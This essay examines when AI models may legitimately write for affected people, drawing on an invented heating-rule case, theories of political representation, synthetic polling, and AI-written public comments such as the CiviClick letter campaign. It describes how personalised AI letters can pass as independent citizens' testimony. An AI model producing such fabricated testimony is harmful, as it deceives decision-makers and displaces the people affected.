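# When an AI should decline to speak on behalf of affected people

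## What an AI is asked to do when it speaks for others

Many requests to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, concern the views of someone other than the person typing. Residents use the models to write to public agencies, some companies use them to answer surveys in place of people, and researchers have them play citizens in mock debates. These uses involve affected people, meaning those whose lives or interests a decision will change, whether or not they take part in making it. Affected people sometimes ask for the text themselves, but in other cases they never learn that it exists. Whether a model should write it depends partly on the much older question of who may speak for others, as well as on questions about AI.

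In an invented case, a city proposes to shorten the notice a landlord must give before cutting off a tenant's heating from fourteen days to three, and residents have a month to comment. During that month, four people use the same chat assistant. A tenant who uses a wheelchair types her complaint, half of it in Portuguese, and asks for a letter in good English. A planner in the housing office asks for a list of objections that disabled tenants may raise. A facilitator who will chair the public meeting asks the assistant to play a tenant so that she can rehearse. A consultant, working for a group that may well be right to oppose the change, asks for 5,000 letters written as if by tenants whom nobody has asked.

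The model could give all four of them this paragraph:

> I use a wheelchair and live on the fourth floor. When the heating went off last January I could not go to my sister's, because her building has no lift. Three days is not enough time to find somewhere warm that I can get into.

### One paragraph, four requests

The tenant wants *drafting for someone*, which means putting into words what an identified person has said they want to say, for that person to approve and send. The sister, the missing lift and the cold January all come from her. If the model added a hospital visit to strengthen the letter, she could remove it, because she sees the letter before it goes to the city. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) presents a spoken form of the same service, in which people in a live discussion each write a point privately and one shared mixed-reality figure speaks it aloud. Other systems give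 the person less control. In *Habermolt* (2026), a scheme for delegating debate, people write their own input and an agent acts for them while they are away. They can inspect and correct what it said afterwards, but others may already have read it.

The planner needs the AI to do what we call *describing a group*, which means reporting, in its own voice and with sources, what members of a group think or are likely to think. A good answer would state that disabled tenants may object to the three days because accessible shelter is hard to find, and would cite a hearing or survey where tenants raised this. The paragraph about the sister could still appear in that answer as an illustration, and a planner in a hurry might copy it into a memo as a quotation. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) describes a tool that helps interface designers think about neurodivergent users and is designed never to speak as one.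 Its model builds an editable account of how someone might use an interface and shows the assumptions behind it. The paper cites earlier criticism that people mistake disability simulations for lived experience, and that such exercises can lower people's estimate of what disabled people can do.

The facilitator is asking the model to *voice a persona*, which means writing in the first person as a member of a group, openly as an exercise or simulation. The facilitator knows the tenant is fictional and loses nothing by it. The consultant wants the model to use the same words to *stand in for people*, which means supplying AI output where a decision-maker expects, or counts, the participation of real people. A city official who opens letter 2,317 will conclude that a woman in a wheelchair had no heating last January.

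| Kind of request | Who asks | Whose voice | Who reads it | What the reader takes it to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting for someone | The tenant | Her own | City officials | Her complaint |
| Describing a group | The planner | The AI's, with sources | The planner | A forecast of objections |
| Voicing a persona | The facilitator | An invented tenant's | The facilitator | A rehearsal |
| Standing in for people | The consultant | 5,000 supposed tenants' | City officials | 5,000 complaints |

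A filter that examined only the paragraph would treat the four cases alike, so it would either turn the tenant away or serve the consultant. But the model rarely has all the information in a row of the table. The consultant can ask for the letters one at a time, claiming each time to be a tenant, and the real tenant may paste in her complaint without saying who she is.

A model's description of people can also become a substitute for them after it is written. This happens if the planner files the list under "consultation with disabled tenants", even though its wording hasn't changed. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that officials may treat a simulated public's forecast that a community would accept a policy as a proxy for the community, especially where real participation would be slower, more expensive or "more resistant". Readers can also be unsure whether a person or an AI is speaking.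 In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), researchers ran a policy process with AI "agent representatives" and asked participants whether they had thought they were speaking with AI agents or humans, with "Not sure" as one of the possible answers.

### Comments, surveys and deliberation

US federal agencies make many of their rules by notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must answer the significant ones. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, entitles interested persons to submit "written data, views, or arguments". A city has its own procedure, but its officials also want information they lack. In *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks people for their reasons, their relevant experience (as a fisherman, for instance) and examples of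 how the rule would affect them. It also warns that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. That advice deals with 5,000 identical letters but is much less use against 5,000 that each describe a different cold night. A language model can write those as easily as it can copy one letter, and its output then replaces testimony.

The city might use a survey to estimate what share of its tenants could find other shelter within three days. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), a policy statement from a site that aggregates polls, starts from the principle that a poll measures opinion by asking people. A synthetic respondent is a language model told to answer survey questions as a certain sort of person, and researchers also call a set of them a silicon sample. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in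 *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describe its answers as approximations of what a person might say, whereas an ordinary survey observes what people do say. Some researchers use such answers only to find faults in a questionnaire before people see it. Others use them to fill gaps in human data, and some vendors now sell whole "samples" with no human respondents. Synthetic respondents are attractive because they cost less. Fewer people respond to surveys than before, as the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026) explains, and polling has become far more expensive. Real respondents also use AI. Rothschild and colleagues mention people who have a model tidy their written answers, which is drafting, and people who deceptively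 send bots to complete the survey, which is standing in.

In public deliberation, people meet, hear evidence and argue before they judge. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, give two reasons for holding such events: participants may reach more considered judgements, and officials learn where groups disagree and why. Because the events are expensive, it is tempting to replace participants with simulated stakeholders, which are language models playing interested parties in a discussion or consultation. The prompt can be very short. One in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) tells the model that it is taking part in a citizens' assembly, names the topic and asks it to deliberate with the other participants. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes a planning system in which simulated residents rate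 proposals and a separate program, the planner, revises the plan in response. In these uses, AI output replaces people who might change their minds after hearing one another and who have to live with the result.

### How a model writes as someone it has never met

A language model begins as a program for predicting text. Developers give it the opening of a document, such as a news story or a forum thread, and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions of what comes next. They repeat this over an enormous body of writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why this produces something like an author. In their example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to track what each of them wants and knows. A model trained on millions of documents can therefore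 write in the voices of many characters.

Further training then turns the predictor into an assistant by reinforcing helpful, accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. Marks and colleagues favour an account in which this training refines one character, the Assistant, while the model can still write others, though they are unsure how complete that account is. *The persona selection model*, a shorter version from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares these characters to Hamlet, whose psychology we can discuss although he isn't real.

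A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as age, job or party. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses a template with the words "as if you are" followed by a description of a group member, which can be as short as "a person aged over 45". Other researchers have the model expand the description first. In one prompt, *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) gives the model four facts (sex, age, education and income) and instructs it, as "a creative writer", to turn them into a portrait of 120 to 150 words with a name, hobbies, a family situation and a most memorable experience. The portrait is supposed to make the reader feel that they are meeting a genuine person. Nearly everything in it beyond the four facts is the model's guess at what would be plausible.

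Neuman (2026) explains in *Justice After Identity* that the model estimates how likely different responses are, given the description of an identity and the model's training history. It can do this without any acquaintance with the person described. Its training text includes accounts by wheelchair users, complaints about landlords and descriptions of cold flats, and it can draw on these to write as a fourth-floor tenant with a sister across town. Neuman adds that a model prompted to be a poor woman does not become poor or face eviction.

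*DOCKET*, a study of US rulemaking (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), includes comments that models wrote after being given the text of a proposed federal rule on renewable fuel. The prompt asked for a comment such as "a real member of the public" would write, but specified no particular person. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, wrote as a Midwestern small-business owner with a modest delivery fleet and a long-standing credit union membership. The provisions also covered advertising by credit unions, so the model had invented someone with a stake in both halves of the text. A smaller model, told to be an ordinary citizen and speak from direct experience, invented a family soybean farm, a biodiesel plant that cut its shifts, and friends and cousins who took second jobs or left town. The comments are well written, but fluency is poor evidence of knowledge. Spangher and colleagues conclude that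 models can follow an instruction about whom to speak for without knowing what that group wants to raise.

### Legitimacy, fabrication and efficiency

Disputes over these requests draw on three arguments. The argument from legitimacy is that the right to speak for people must come from them or from some arrangement they can hold to account. On this view, as Neuman argues, a government cannot meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. The argument from fabrication is that a first-person account of something nobody lived through gives readers false evidence, however good the cause. AAPOR (2026) took a similar view of an organisation that released polls nobody had answered and called them a social experiment. The argument from efficiency is that consulting people takes time and money, and that a model can help more of them write in, or help officials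 foresee an objection, where the realistic alternative may be no consultation at all. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) finds that researchers use persona prompts for a similar reason, when real participants are slow or expensive to recruit.

One of these arguments can hold when another fails. If the planner's simulated tenants were accurate and every page were clearly labeled, the charge of fabrication would no longer apply, but a disabled tenant could still object that nobody had asked her.

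## What entitles anyone to speak for other people

Long before language models existed, people complained, as the disabled tenant does, that politicians, charities and novelists spoke for them without asking. Political theorists have several accounts of when this objection succeeds, most of them written with legislators and activists in mind. The accounts differ on what makes someone a representative, and only some of them lead to a definite conclusion about an AI.

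### Permission, answerability and acting for someone

Much of the modern debate starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which examined the different ways people use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sorts the results into four views. The formalistic view concerns how representatives come to hold their role (authorisation) and how the represented can punish or remove those who serve them badly (accountability). On the descriptive view, representatives resemble the people they represent, as when a parliament has roughly the same share of farmers as the country. The symbolic view covers anything that stands for a people as a flag does. The substantive view, to which Pitkin gave most weight, concerns what representatives do for people. She defined representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive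 to them", a definition that the political theorist Saward quotes and then criticises in *The Representative Claim* (2006).

Authorisation quickly settles two of the four heating requests. The tenant who wants a letter in good English has given permission and will read the letter before it goes out, while the 5,000 supposed tenants have given none. Accountability is harder to apply because it requires somebody who can suffer a consequence, and a model has no office or standing among the tenants to lose. If the tenants disown what it wrote, they have to turn to the consultant who ordered the letters or the official who relied on them.

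Acting for someone is different from predicting what they would do. Pitkin imagines representing Jones, who is bad with numbers, at a business conference. Faced with a decision, Jones would despair at the figures and probably choose wrongly, but his representative surely has no duty to do the same. A model that exactly reproduced tenants' likely answers, including their misreadings of the proposed rule, would likewise be imitating them without acting for them.

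Pitkin then turns to the old dispute over whether representatives should follow instructions or use their own judgement about people's welfare, and argues that the meaning of "representation" sets only outer limits on the answer. On either view, a representative must be responsive, meaning that the people represented must be able to influence what the representative does. *Habermolt* partly meets this requirement because it lets people inspect and correct what an agent said for them, but letters that tenants know nothing about do not meet it at all.

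### Claims that people can accept or reject

Saward objects that Pitkin treats the represented as already known, so that a representative merely passes on information about them. In practice, politicians and their scriptwriters choose a picture of their constituents and try to get others to accept it. Saward therefore studies representation as a claim with five parts. A maker presents an audience with a subject that stands for an object, and the object is related to a referent. In the heating case, the consultant is the maker and the invented letter-writers are the subject. The object is a picture of tenants as people who could not cope with three days' notice. The referent is the actual tenants, who may or may not match the picture, and the audience is the city's officials.

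The people described in any such claim can dispute it, for example by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?" Saward calls this reading back. In Britain's 2005 general election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, depicted the public as deeply worried about immigration, but the vote did not substantially support that depiction. Claims can also silence people, by speaking in their place or by making their absence seem natural. Saward warned in 2006 that these claims could become weapons for elites with privileged access to "technologies and institutions of claim-making", which describes the consultant's position fairly well.

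In *Making Representations*, a later summary of his theory, Saward argues that a claim to represent people is democratically legitimate if the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions, and that theorists can't decide this from outside. This doesn't rule out an AI in advance. If a disabled tenants' association read a model's account of its members' objections, corrected it and adopted it, the claim would have the acceptance Saward requires. The secret letters fail because tenants can't accept or reject a claim they never see. The theory offers little guidance on the planner's private list of objections, since the planner has not yet made a claim to an audience.

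A claim to speak for people may produce the opinion that later seems to confirm it. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that if politicians shape their voters' preferences, those preferences can't serve as an independent test of what the politicians do. The article also distinguishes acting for people from portraying them as something. A model that describes disabled tenants to a planner is only portraying them, but the description becomes an act on their behalf when somebody uses it as the tenants' contribution to the decision.

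The philosopher Wendy Salkin studies spokespeople whom nobody elected. Her book *Speaking for Others* (2024) defines an informal political representative as a person or group that an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on public matters, without any systematic election or selection. In one of her examples, a neighbour complains at a council meeting in a purely personal capacity, the councillors hear the complaint as the whole neighbourhood's, and the neighbour becomes the neighbourhood's representative without having wanted to. Another example is Booker T. Washington. The governor who introduced him before a speech in 1895 called him "a representative of Negro enterprise and Negro civilization", and presidents later sought his advice on race relations. Even W. E. B. Du Bois, one of his most persistent critics, acknowledged him as the recognised spokesman of ten million people.

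Salkin writes about human beings, and it's a stretch to call software a representative. But the mechanism works even when the speaker is unwilling or unaware. A council could treat a model's output the same way it treated the neighbour, and a line at the top disclaiming any right to speak for tenants might not prevent this. Townsend and Lupin discuss human cases in which listeners keep treating someone as a group's voice despite repeated protests from both the speaker and the group.

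Because people can so easily become representatives, Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, gives them two sets of duties. The first concerns how they treat the people they represent, and the second concerns how they advance those people's cause before others. Under the first set, representatives must consult the group, welcome criticism, be open about what they are doing, and train competitors so that the group doesn't depend on them alone. When the two sets conflict, the first takes priority unless there is a special justification. About 40,000 Black residents rode the buses in Montgomery, Alabama, before the boycott of 1955, too many for the organisers to consult one by one, so they consulted the leaders of smaller communities. Martin Luther King drove around the city to see how many people were taking part, and later published an account of his closed-door talks with the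 city and the bus company.

A model answering one request can do little to fulfil these duties. It can't phone the tenants, and it usually never learns what happened to its text. The duties fall on whoever uses the text, and Salkin's test of consultation is whether that person has done their best to reach the members of the group who are known and available. A city housing office with a register of tenants can easily meet this test, so failing it is hard to excuse.

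### What the speaker has lived through

A different tradition focuses on who is speaking. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and do, so the same sentence can have different effects when different people say it. Her opening example is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist who wrote in the first person as Native Canadian women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were disempowering for Native authors, and Cameron agreed. Their request did not depend on finding mistakes in the books. Better research would not have met it, because Cameron would still have taken up the same space. A model that writes convincing testimony in the voice of wheelchair users is open to the same complaint, and it produces far more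 text than a novelist.

Alcoff doesn't conclude that people should speak only for themselves. Silence lets whoever already dominates the discussion keep dominating it, and comfortable people can use it to avoid criticism. She asks speakers to distrust their urge to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, remain answerable for it, and look at its probable effects.

This only partly answers the question for AI. The people behind a model's sources have social positions, though readers may think the model is neutral because it has no class or nationality itself. Neuman notes that affluent and institutionally connected people produce and preserve more of the documents on which models train, and that marginalised groups may enter the record through outsiders' descriptions. A model's portrayal of a "tenant in a wheelchair" may therefore draw heavily on the accounts of social workers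 and journalists. Alcoff's point about silence is easier to apply. If a model refused to tell the planner anything about disabled tenants, she would fall back on her own assumptions about them.

In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that having a representative who has shared a group's experiences is worth some disadvantages in four settings: where the group distrusts outsiders, where its interests are "uncrystallized" (its members haven't yet worked them into clear positions), where others have long treated it as unfit to rule, and where past discrimination has damaged the government's legitimacy in its eyes. Shared experience improves the quality of discussion in the first two settings, while in the last two the benefit comes from members of the group visibly holding positions of power.

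No amount of AI text supplies that presence. Uncrystallised interests are also hard for a language model to identify, because it learns from what people have written, and people have not yet put these interests into words. *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited* (Mansbridge, 2023) gives childcare and sexual harassment as examples of issues that used to lack clear positions and that candidates now campaign on. During a negotiation, representatives who share a background with their constituents can notice in themselves concerns that nobody has yet stated, and can weigh them roughly as their constituents would. A model may guess at such concerns by combining things it has read about housing and disability, and some of the guesses may be good, but someone would have to ask disabled tenants to find out which.

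The effects of distrust are harder to predict. Mansbridge cites research in which Black constituents in the United States were more likely to contact Black representatives, who in turn were more likely to answer Black citizens asking for help, even those from outside their districts. Some tenants might conceivably tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a housing officer. That would make the chatbot a good way to collect their views, which is different from inventing them.

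Mansbridge also holds that shared experience matters much more in discussion than in counting votes. Each group that might contribute new information or "ongoing insights" to a discussion should have at least one person there who can speak for it, because the relevant point may only come up when somebody else makes a proposal. On this view, an AI forecast is more defensible as an estimate of how many tenants oppose the change than as a way to represent them in the discussion.

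Resembling the people affected is also not enough by itself to entitle someone to speak for them. Mansbridge recalls research on New Hampshire, which had the highest proportion of women legislators of any US state and paid its legislators $200 a year in 1972. Many of the women were older homemakers who had little wish for a political career, and most did not see themselves as acting for women. A tenant on the housing board might likewise ignore other tenants, whom a careful outsider might serve well.

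### If the prediction were accurate

Suppose, though, that a model could correctly predict every tenant's answer to the city's proposal. What would the city then lose by not consulting anyone?

The case for prediction looks strongest where asking people was never realistic. Courts often have to decide what a reasonable person would have done or understood. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) cites *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, in which a judge held that no reasonable person would have taken a television advertisement as a genuine offer of a fighter jet. She had to work out alone how Pepsi's teenage audience would have seen it. Arbel repeated three published experiments on lay judgement, using language models in place of people, and collected about 10,000 simulated decisions, each from a fresh session so that a model could not adjust one answer to match another.

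The models reproduced several patterns that a reader of legal textbooks wouldn't expect. When judging negligence, they gave more weight to social conformity than to costs and benefits, as the human subjects had. Like ordinary consumers, they judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than how much each one matters. Arbel recommends that judges consult such results as they would a dictionary, and leaves the decision to them.

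The judge in the Pepsi case needed to know how a certain kind of viewer would read an advertisement. A reliable forecast can supply that, so she did not owe the teenagers a hearing. Some of what a city needs to know about its tenants is similar, such as what share of them have somewhere warm to go at three days' notice. For questions of this sort, an accurate enough prediction is about as good as asking. But establishing its accuracy requires asking at least some of the people and comparing their answers with the prediction, then doing so again when circumstances change.

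But a consultation also lets people act. Agreeing, refusing and voting change what other people may do next, which a forecast can't do. A neighbour who would certainly lend you her ladder still has to say yes before you may take it, and a city that could forecast a referendum exactly would still have to hold it. A tenant at a hearing can ask why the landlords want the change, or offer to accept seven days if they supply electric heaters. A perfect model might predict that offer, but the landlords would still need the tenant to make the bargain.

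Neuman puts the point in terms of standing. *Justice After Identity* is mostly sympathetic to using AI in moral and political reasoning. It explores whether models that draw on many social viewpoints might reach a kind of impartiality that no individual can, and it suggests that simulated citizens could help policymakers find out whom a proposal will burden and which objections to expect. But a serious simulation would have to reproduce how a group's members weigh one thing against another and where they disagree, not just copy their vocabulary or match their average survey answers.

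Neuman argues that even a simulation that passed would not count as consultation, because people have political standing as well as opinions. Neuman uses the term "technocratic ventriloquism" for representing people synthetically, with no voice or accountability. The paper argues that affected people should be able to correct a model's account of them, dispute how much weight it gives to different views, and take part in the institutions that act on its advice.

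Salkin writes that institutions should satisfy our interests *because* they are our interests, and not by happy accident. A defender of prediction could argue that a city that based its housing policy on accurate forecasts of its tenants' views would seem to pass this test, since the policy would change whenever those views did. Such a city would be more responsive than one that ignored its tenants, but the tenants would have no control over the arrangement. They could not decide to withhold their views, and if officials changed the model or stopped consulting it, tenants would have no recognised way to object.

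Neuman's brief argument doesn't specify which decisions create an obligation to consult, which limits the claim that no amount of accuracy is enough. A planner thinking through likely objections before she writes a questionnaire doesn't yet owe anyone a hearing, and making a forecast wrongs no one. Laws and official promises create some duties to consult. Beyond those, people will disagree about how much a decision must burden someone before she can demand a say. Where the duty does exist, though, a more accurate model brings officials no closer to fulfilling it.

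### Human advocates are unelected too

By this standard, much respectable human advocacy may seem illegitimate. The singer Bono became an international spokesman on HIV and AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa, though nobody there elected him. In 2015 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented himself as the emissary of the whole Jewish people in opposing a nuclear agreement with Iran. Salkin quotes a critic who pointed out that 52 per cent of American Jews supported President Obama's diplomacy with Iran. Charities, community leaders and civil servants often speak for people they have never met, and sometimes misstate their views. If we tolerate these advocates, it seems arbitrary to object to a model that might be more accurate.

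Salkin gives the most persuasive version of this reply by showing who depends on unelected advocates. In parts of the United States, the law forbids people on sex-offender registers to live near schools, parks or day-care centres, which can leave them with almost nowhere to live. Few legislators will take up their case because they fear the voters. Advocacy groups and the documentary maker Louis Theroux have presented their interests to the public instead. Like them, a model doesn't face election, and it would be doing similar work if it set out the effects of these laws, with sources.

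The comparison with human advocates defeats any rule that only elected people, or only members of a group, may say what the group needs. It also shows that occasional inaccuracy isn't enough reason to exclude an AI. But it does less to justify letting an AI stand in for people, because listening to a human advocate doesn't fulfil a duty to consult them either. The journalist George Monbiot complained that because world leaders saw Bono as the representative of the poor, they didn't invite the poor to speak. Leaders who listen to Bono haven't thereby consulted anyone in Malawi, and replacing him with a model that knows more about Malawi wouldn't change that.

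Human spokespeople also have rivals. Salkin counts this as an advantage of informal representation, because a group can have as many unofficial spokespeople as can find an audience, whereas a parliament has a fixed number of seats. These spokespeople can contest one another's claims, as Du Bois contested Washington's. Ten officials who consult the same model about the same tenants may get ten versions of one opinion and mistake them for independent agreement. And when a human advocate misrepresents people, those people know whom to confront. A model's users can provide some of the same checks by publishing what they asked it and inviting the group to respond, but few will do so unless someone requires it.

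### People who cannot be asked

When people can't be reached, Salkin recommends consulting proxies, such as a prisoner's friends, relatives or lawyer. If a group of people has disappeared, the proxies can be others who were once in the same position. The same advice covers young children and people whose conditions prevent them from communicating. Because none of these people can be asked directly, speaking for them always involves some guesswork.

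When patients are too ill to decide about treatment, doctors usually turn to a relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when they had already discussed the patient's wishes, or when the patient had chosen them and so given them the right to speak.

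Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed supplementing relatives with a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggested adapting a language model to the individual, using material such as the patient's own writing and past treatment decisions. If such a tool were right more than 68 per cent of the time, that would be a strong reason to let relatives and doctors see its estimate, since the practice it would assist already aims to predict the patient's wishes. It wouldn't follow that the tool should replace the relative. Some patients care more about who decides than about getting the choice they would have made, and the doctor can question a spouse, who also has to live with the result. A patient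 who is still well could test the predictor, correct its mistakes and sign a document saying how much weight it should have. That would give it an authorisation that no simulated tenant has, though the doctor should still ask the patient herself if she wakes up.

Dead people can't correct those who speak for them. In May 2025 an Arizona court watched a video of Chris Pelkey, an army veteran whom Gabriel Horcasitas had shot dead in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words, and her family used AI to produce his face and voice. The figure said at the start that it was an AI recreation, then told Horcasitas that in another life the two might have been friends, and spoke of forgiveness. Wales herself was not ready to forgive him. The judge, Todd Lang, praised the video and said he had heard the forgiveness in it. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half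 years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had requested, so there is no obvious sign that the video led to a lighter sentence.

Wales had a better claim to speak than most people who write in another's voice. She knew her brother well, Arizona law lets a dead victim's close relatives address the court, and the video disclosed what it was. Her use of the first person is harder to defend. If she had told the judge she believed her brother would have forgiven the man who killed him, the judge would have received the same information and could have asked why she believed it. The video instead showed her brother's likeness expressing that belief as his own, and the judge's remark suggests how easily a listener can take such words as the dead man's, even after a clear disclosure.

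Future generations pose a different problem because they have no past lives from which we could infer their wishes. Saward mentions theorists who would extend representation to them, and to non-human nature, through ideas such as stewardship. A model can help a steward estimate how hot a city may be in 2100 or what a repair will cost by then. A first-person speech that the model wrote as a resident of 2100 would add little, and nobody alive could check it. Today's decisions will also help shape what those residents want, so their predicted approval is weak evidence that a decision was right. Arguments about what we owe them have to rest mostly on their likely needs.

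Refugees are in none of these positions, although distance, language and danger can make them hard to reach. 404 Media reported in July 2025 on two AI avatars from the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research. Amina was a fictional woman who had fled Sudan and lived in a refugee camp in Chad, and Abdalla was a fictional soldier in the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's war. Eduardo Albrecht, who worked on the avatars with students, described the project as playing around with a concept, not a proposal for the UN to adopt. A paper on the experiment nevertheless suggested that such avatars could help make a case quickly to donors. It also reported that people who tried the avatars in workshops raised objections, including that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life".

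Amina was a persona in a classroom exercise, and students who knew she was fictional could learn something from questioning her. The objection is stronger against the proposal about donors, because donors decide which needs to pay for, and a fictional woman would take the place of real women whom aid workers meet every day. Some refugees can't safely appear under their own names, and others speak languages that no donor understands. An interpreter, an anonymous recording or a model that translates their words would address those obstacles and still let the refugees decide what to say.

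## AI-written comments to government agencies

In principle, anyone can comment on a rule proposed by a US federal agency, through a process called notice and comment, without a lawyer, a fee or an invitation. Agencies generally don't check who wrote the comments. This openness helps a tenant who writes her complaint half in Portuguese, but it helps a consultant who submits 5,000 letters just as much.

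### What an agency has to do with a comment

The US Department of Labor published *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026) in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, at the end of March, with comments due by 1 June. It concerned 401(k) plans, the workplace accounts in which many Americans save for retirement. The people who choose a plan's investments have a legal duty to choose prudently, and savers can sue them if they don't. The department proposed to presume that those who choose the investments had met this duty if they properly considered six factors, including fees and how easily an investment can be sold. More plans would probably then offer private equity and other assets that ordinary savers rarely hold.

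The department received more than 47,000 comments, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. DOL’s 401(k) Rule Analysis of Public Comments* (2026), a summary by a law firm that favours the rule. It has to answer only the significant ones, roughly those that raise a relevant point that would call for changing the rule if correct. Two trade associations for asset managers raised such a point. They argued that by tying its examples about selling investments quickly to a regulation written for mutual funds, the department could bias plans against collective investment trusts, another type of pooled fund. If the department neither rewrites the examples nor explains why it kept them, anyone who later challenges the rule in court can use that against it.

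Once staff have read the comments, the agency may adopt the proposal, revise it or drop it. If it makes changes that nobody could have foreseen from the original notice, it has to publish a new proposal and take comments again. Otherwise it publishes the final rule and its reasons, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. People whom the rule harms can then sue, and a judge will consider, among other things, whether the agency dealt reasonably with the objections it received. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a federal plan to cut smog that drifts across state lines. Commenters had asked whether the plan's calculations would still hold if some states dropped out, and the Court thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not answered adequately.

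This procedure does not require the agency to count comments. Commenters are self-selected, so their totals don't show what the public thinks, and Congress gave the decision to the agency, not to the commenters. In *NRDC v. EPA* (1987), a federal appeals court rejected the idea that the majority of commenters should prevail because of their numbers. A judge reviewing the retirement rule would consider whether the point about investment trusts was sound, regardless of whether two associations or 20,000 people had raised it.

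### Why the count still matters

Gibson Dunn classes about 43,000 of the retirement comments as form letters based on templates from organisations. Roughly 31,000 opposed the rule and 12,000 supported it. Among comments of 500 words or more, 121 supported the rule and 101 opposed it. Gibson Dunn calls this "a pronounced majority", which seems overstated. Length isn't a legal test, and one paragraph from a saver who needed her money and could not get it out of a fund might matter more than a hundred pages of praise.

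Reporters notice the larger number. Axios' *Trump rule for private equity in 401(k)s gets 40k comments* (2026) put the count in its headline and added, "Yes, that is a lot." It also reported that thousands of supporting comments mentioned the "democratization" of alternative assets. Most of the supporting comments were form letters, so the word probably came from whoever wrote the templates. A version of it also appears in the title of the presidential order behind the rule. A reader could easily have assumed that thousands of savers had thought of it independently.

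Officials have their own reasons to care how many comments they receive. Legislators can cut an agency's budget, and its leaders can see from a large number of comments that a fight is likely. Many state and local boards also include elected politicians, who may want to know how many of their voters are angry as well as whether the complaint has merit. Genuine form letters help them judge this, since each signer cared enough to add a name. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public participation depends on this small effort. If AI reduces the effort to zero, he says, officials can no longer tell what matters to people.

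### From a client to an inbox

In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections, the public affairs consultant Matt Klink explained how he ran a letter-writing campaign against two gas heating rules. The rules were proposed by the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Klink hired CiviClick, a company whose software generates messages to officials. He and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, were advertising their services, so their claims about the campaign's effect need caution, but they describe its stages clearly.

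Klink raised the money and set the goal. CiviClick guaranteed results, supplied contacts from what Clevinger called its database of advocates, turned the district's technical language into an appeal about household budgets, and approached more than half a million people. Halfway through the campaign, the district amended its proposal, and staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. The campaign restarted and produced three times as many emails as in the first round. It sent more than 20,000 in all.

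Officials see the letters but not the most important step, when somebody on the contact list reads the appeal and decides whether to send one. If one person in 25 agreed, half a million contacts would yield 20,000 genuine letters, so volume alone isn't evidence of fraud. But a company that holds people's names, addresses and a draft letter for each could also send letters for those who never replied, and these would look the same as the genuine ones.

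People may also agree to a letter because the rule was described to them inaccurately. Klink told the interviewer that one of the rules covered air conditioners, and that people replacing a unit would be unable to buy a gas one or would have to pay a tax on it. The rules covered furnaces and water heaters, and residents could still have bought gas models, although manufacturers would probably have passed a fee on to them. If the appeals to residents contained similar mistakes, some residents may have sincerely objected to a rule that nobody had proposed.

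Clevinger contrasted CiviClick's "personalized 1-to-1 messages" with the standard letters that most such companies send. Officials can tell from identical letters that somebody organised them. They lose that clue when a language model varies each letter with a few facts from the contact list, such as a person's town or the age of their house. Organising people to write is lawful, and unions and charities do it all the time. It becomes astroturfing when the organiser disguises the campaign as the independent action of many ordinary people. Several AI companies forbid customers to use their models for astroturfing.

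### The South Coast vote

The district had spent nearly two years on Rules 1111 and 1121. They would have charged a fee on each gas appliance sold and set manufacturers sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30 per cent of heater sales in 2027 to 90 per cent in 2036. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives, Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The board rejected them 7 to 5 in June 2025 and sent them back to a committee.

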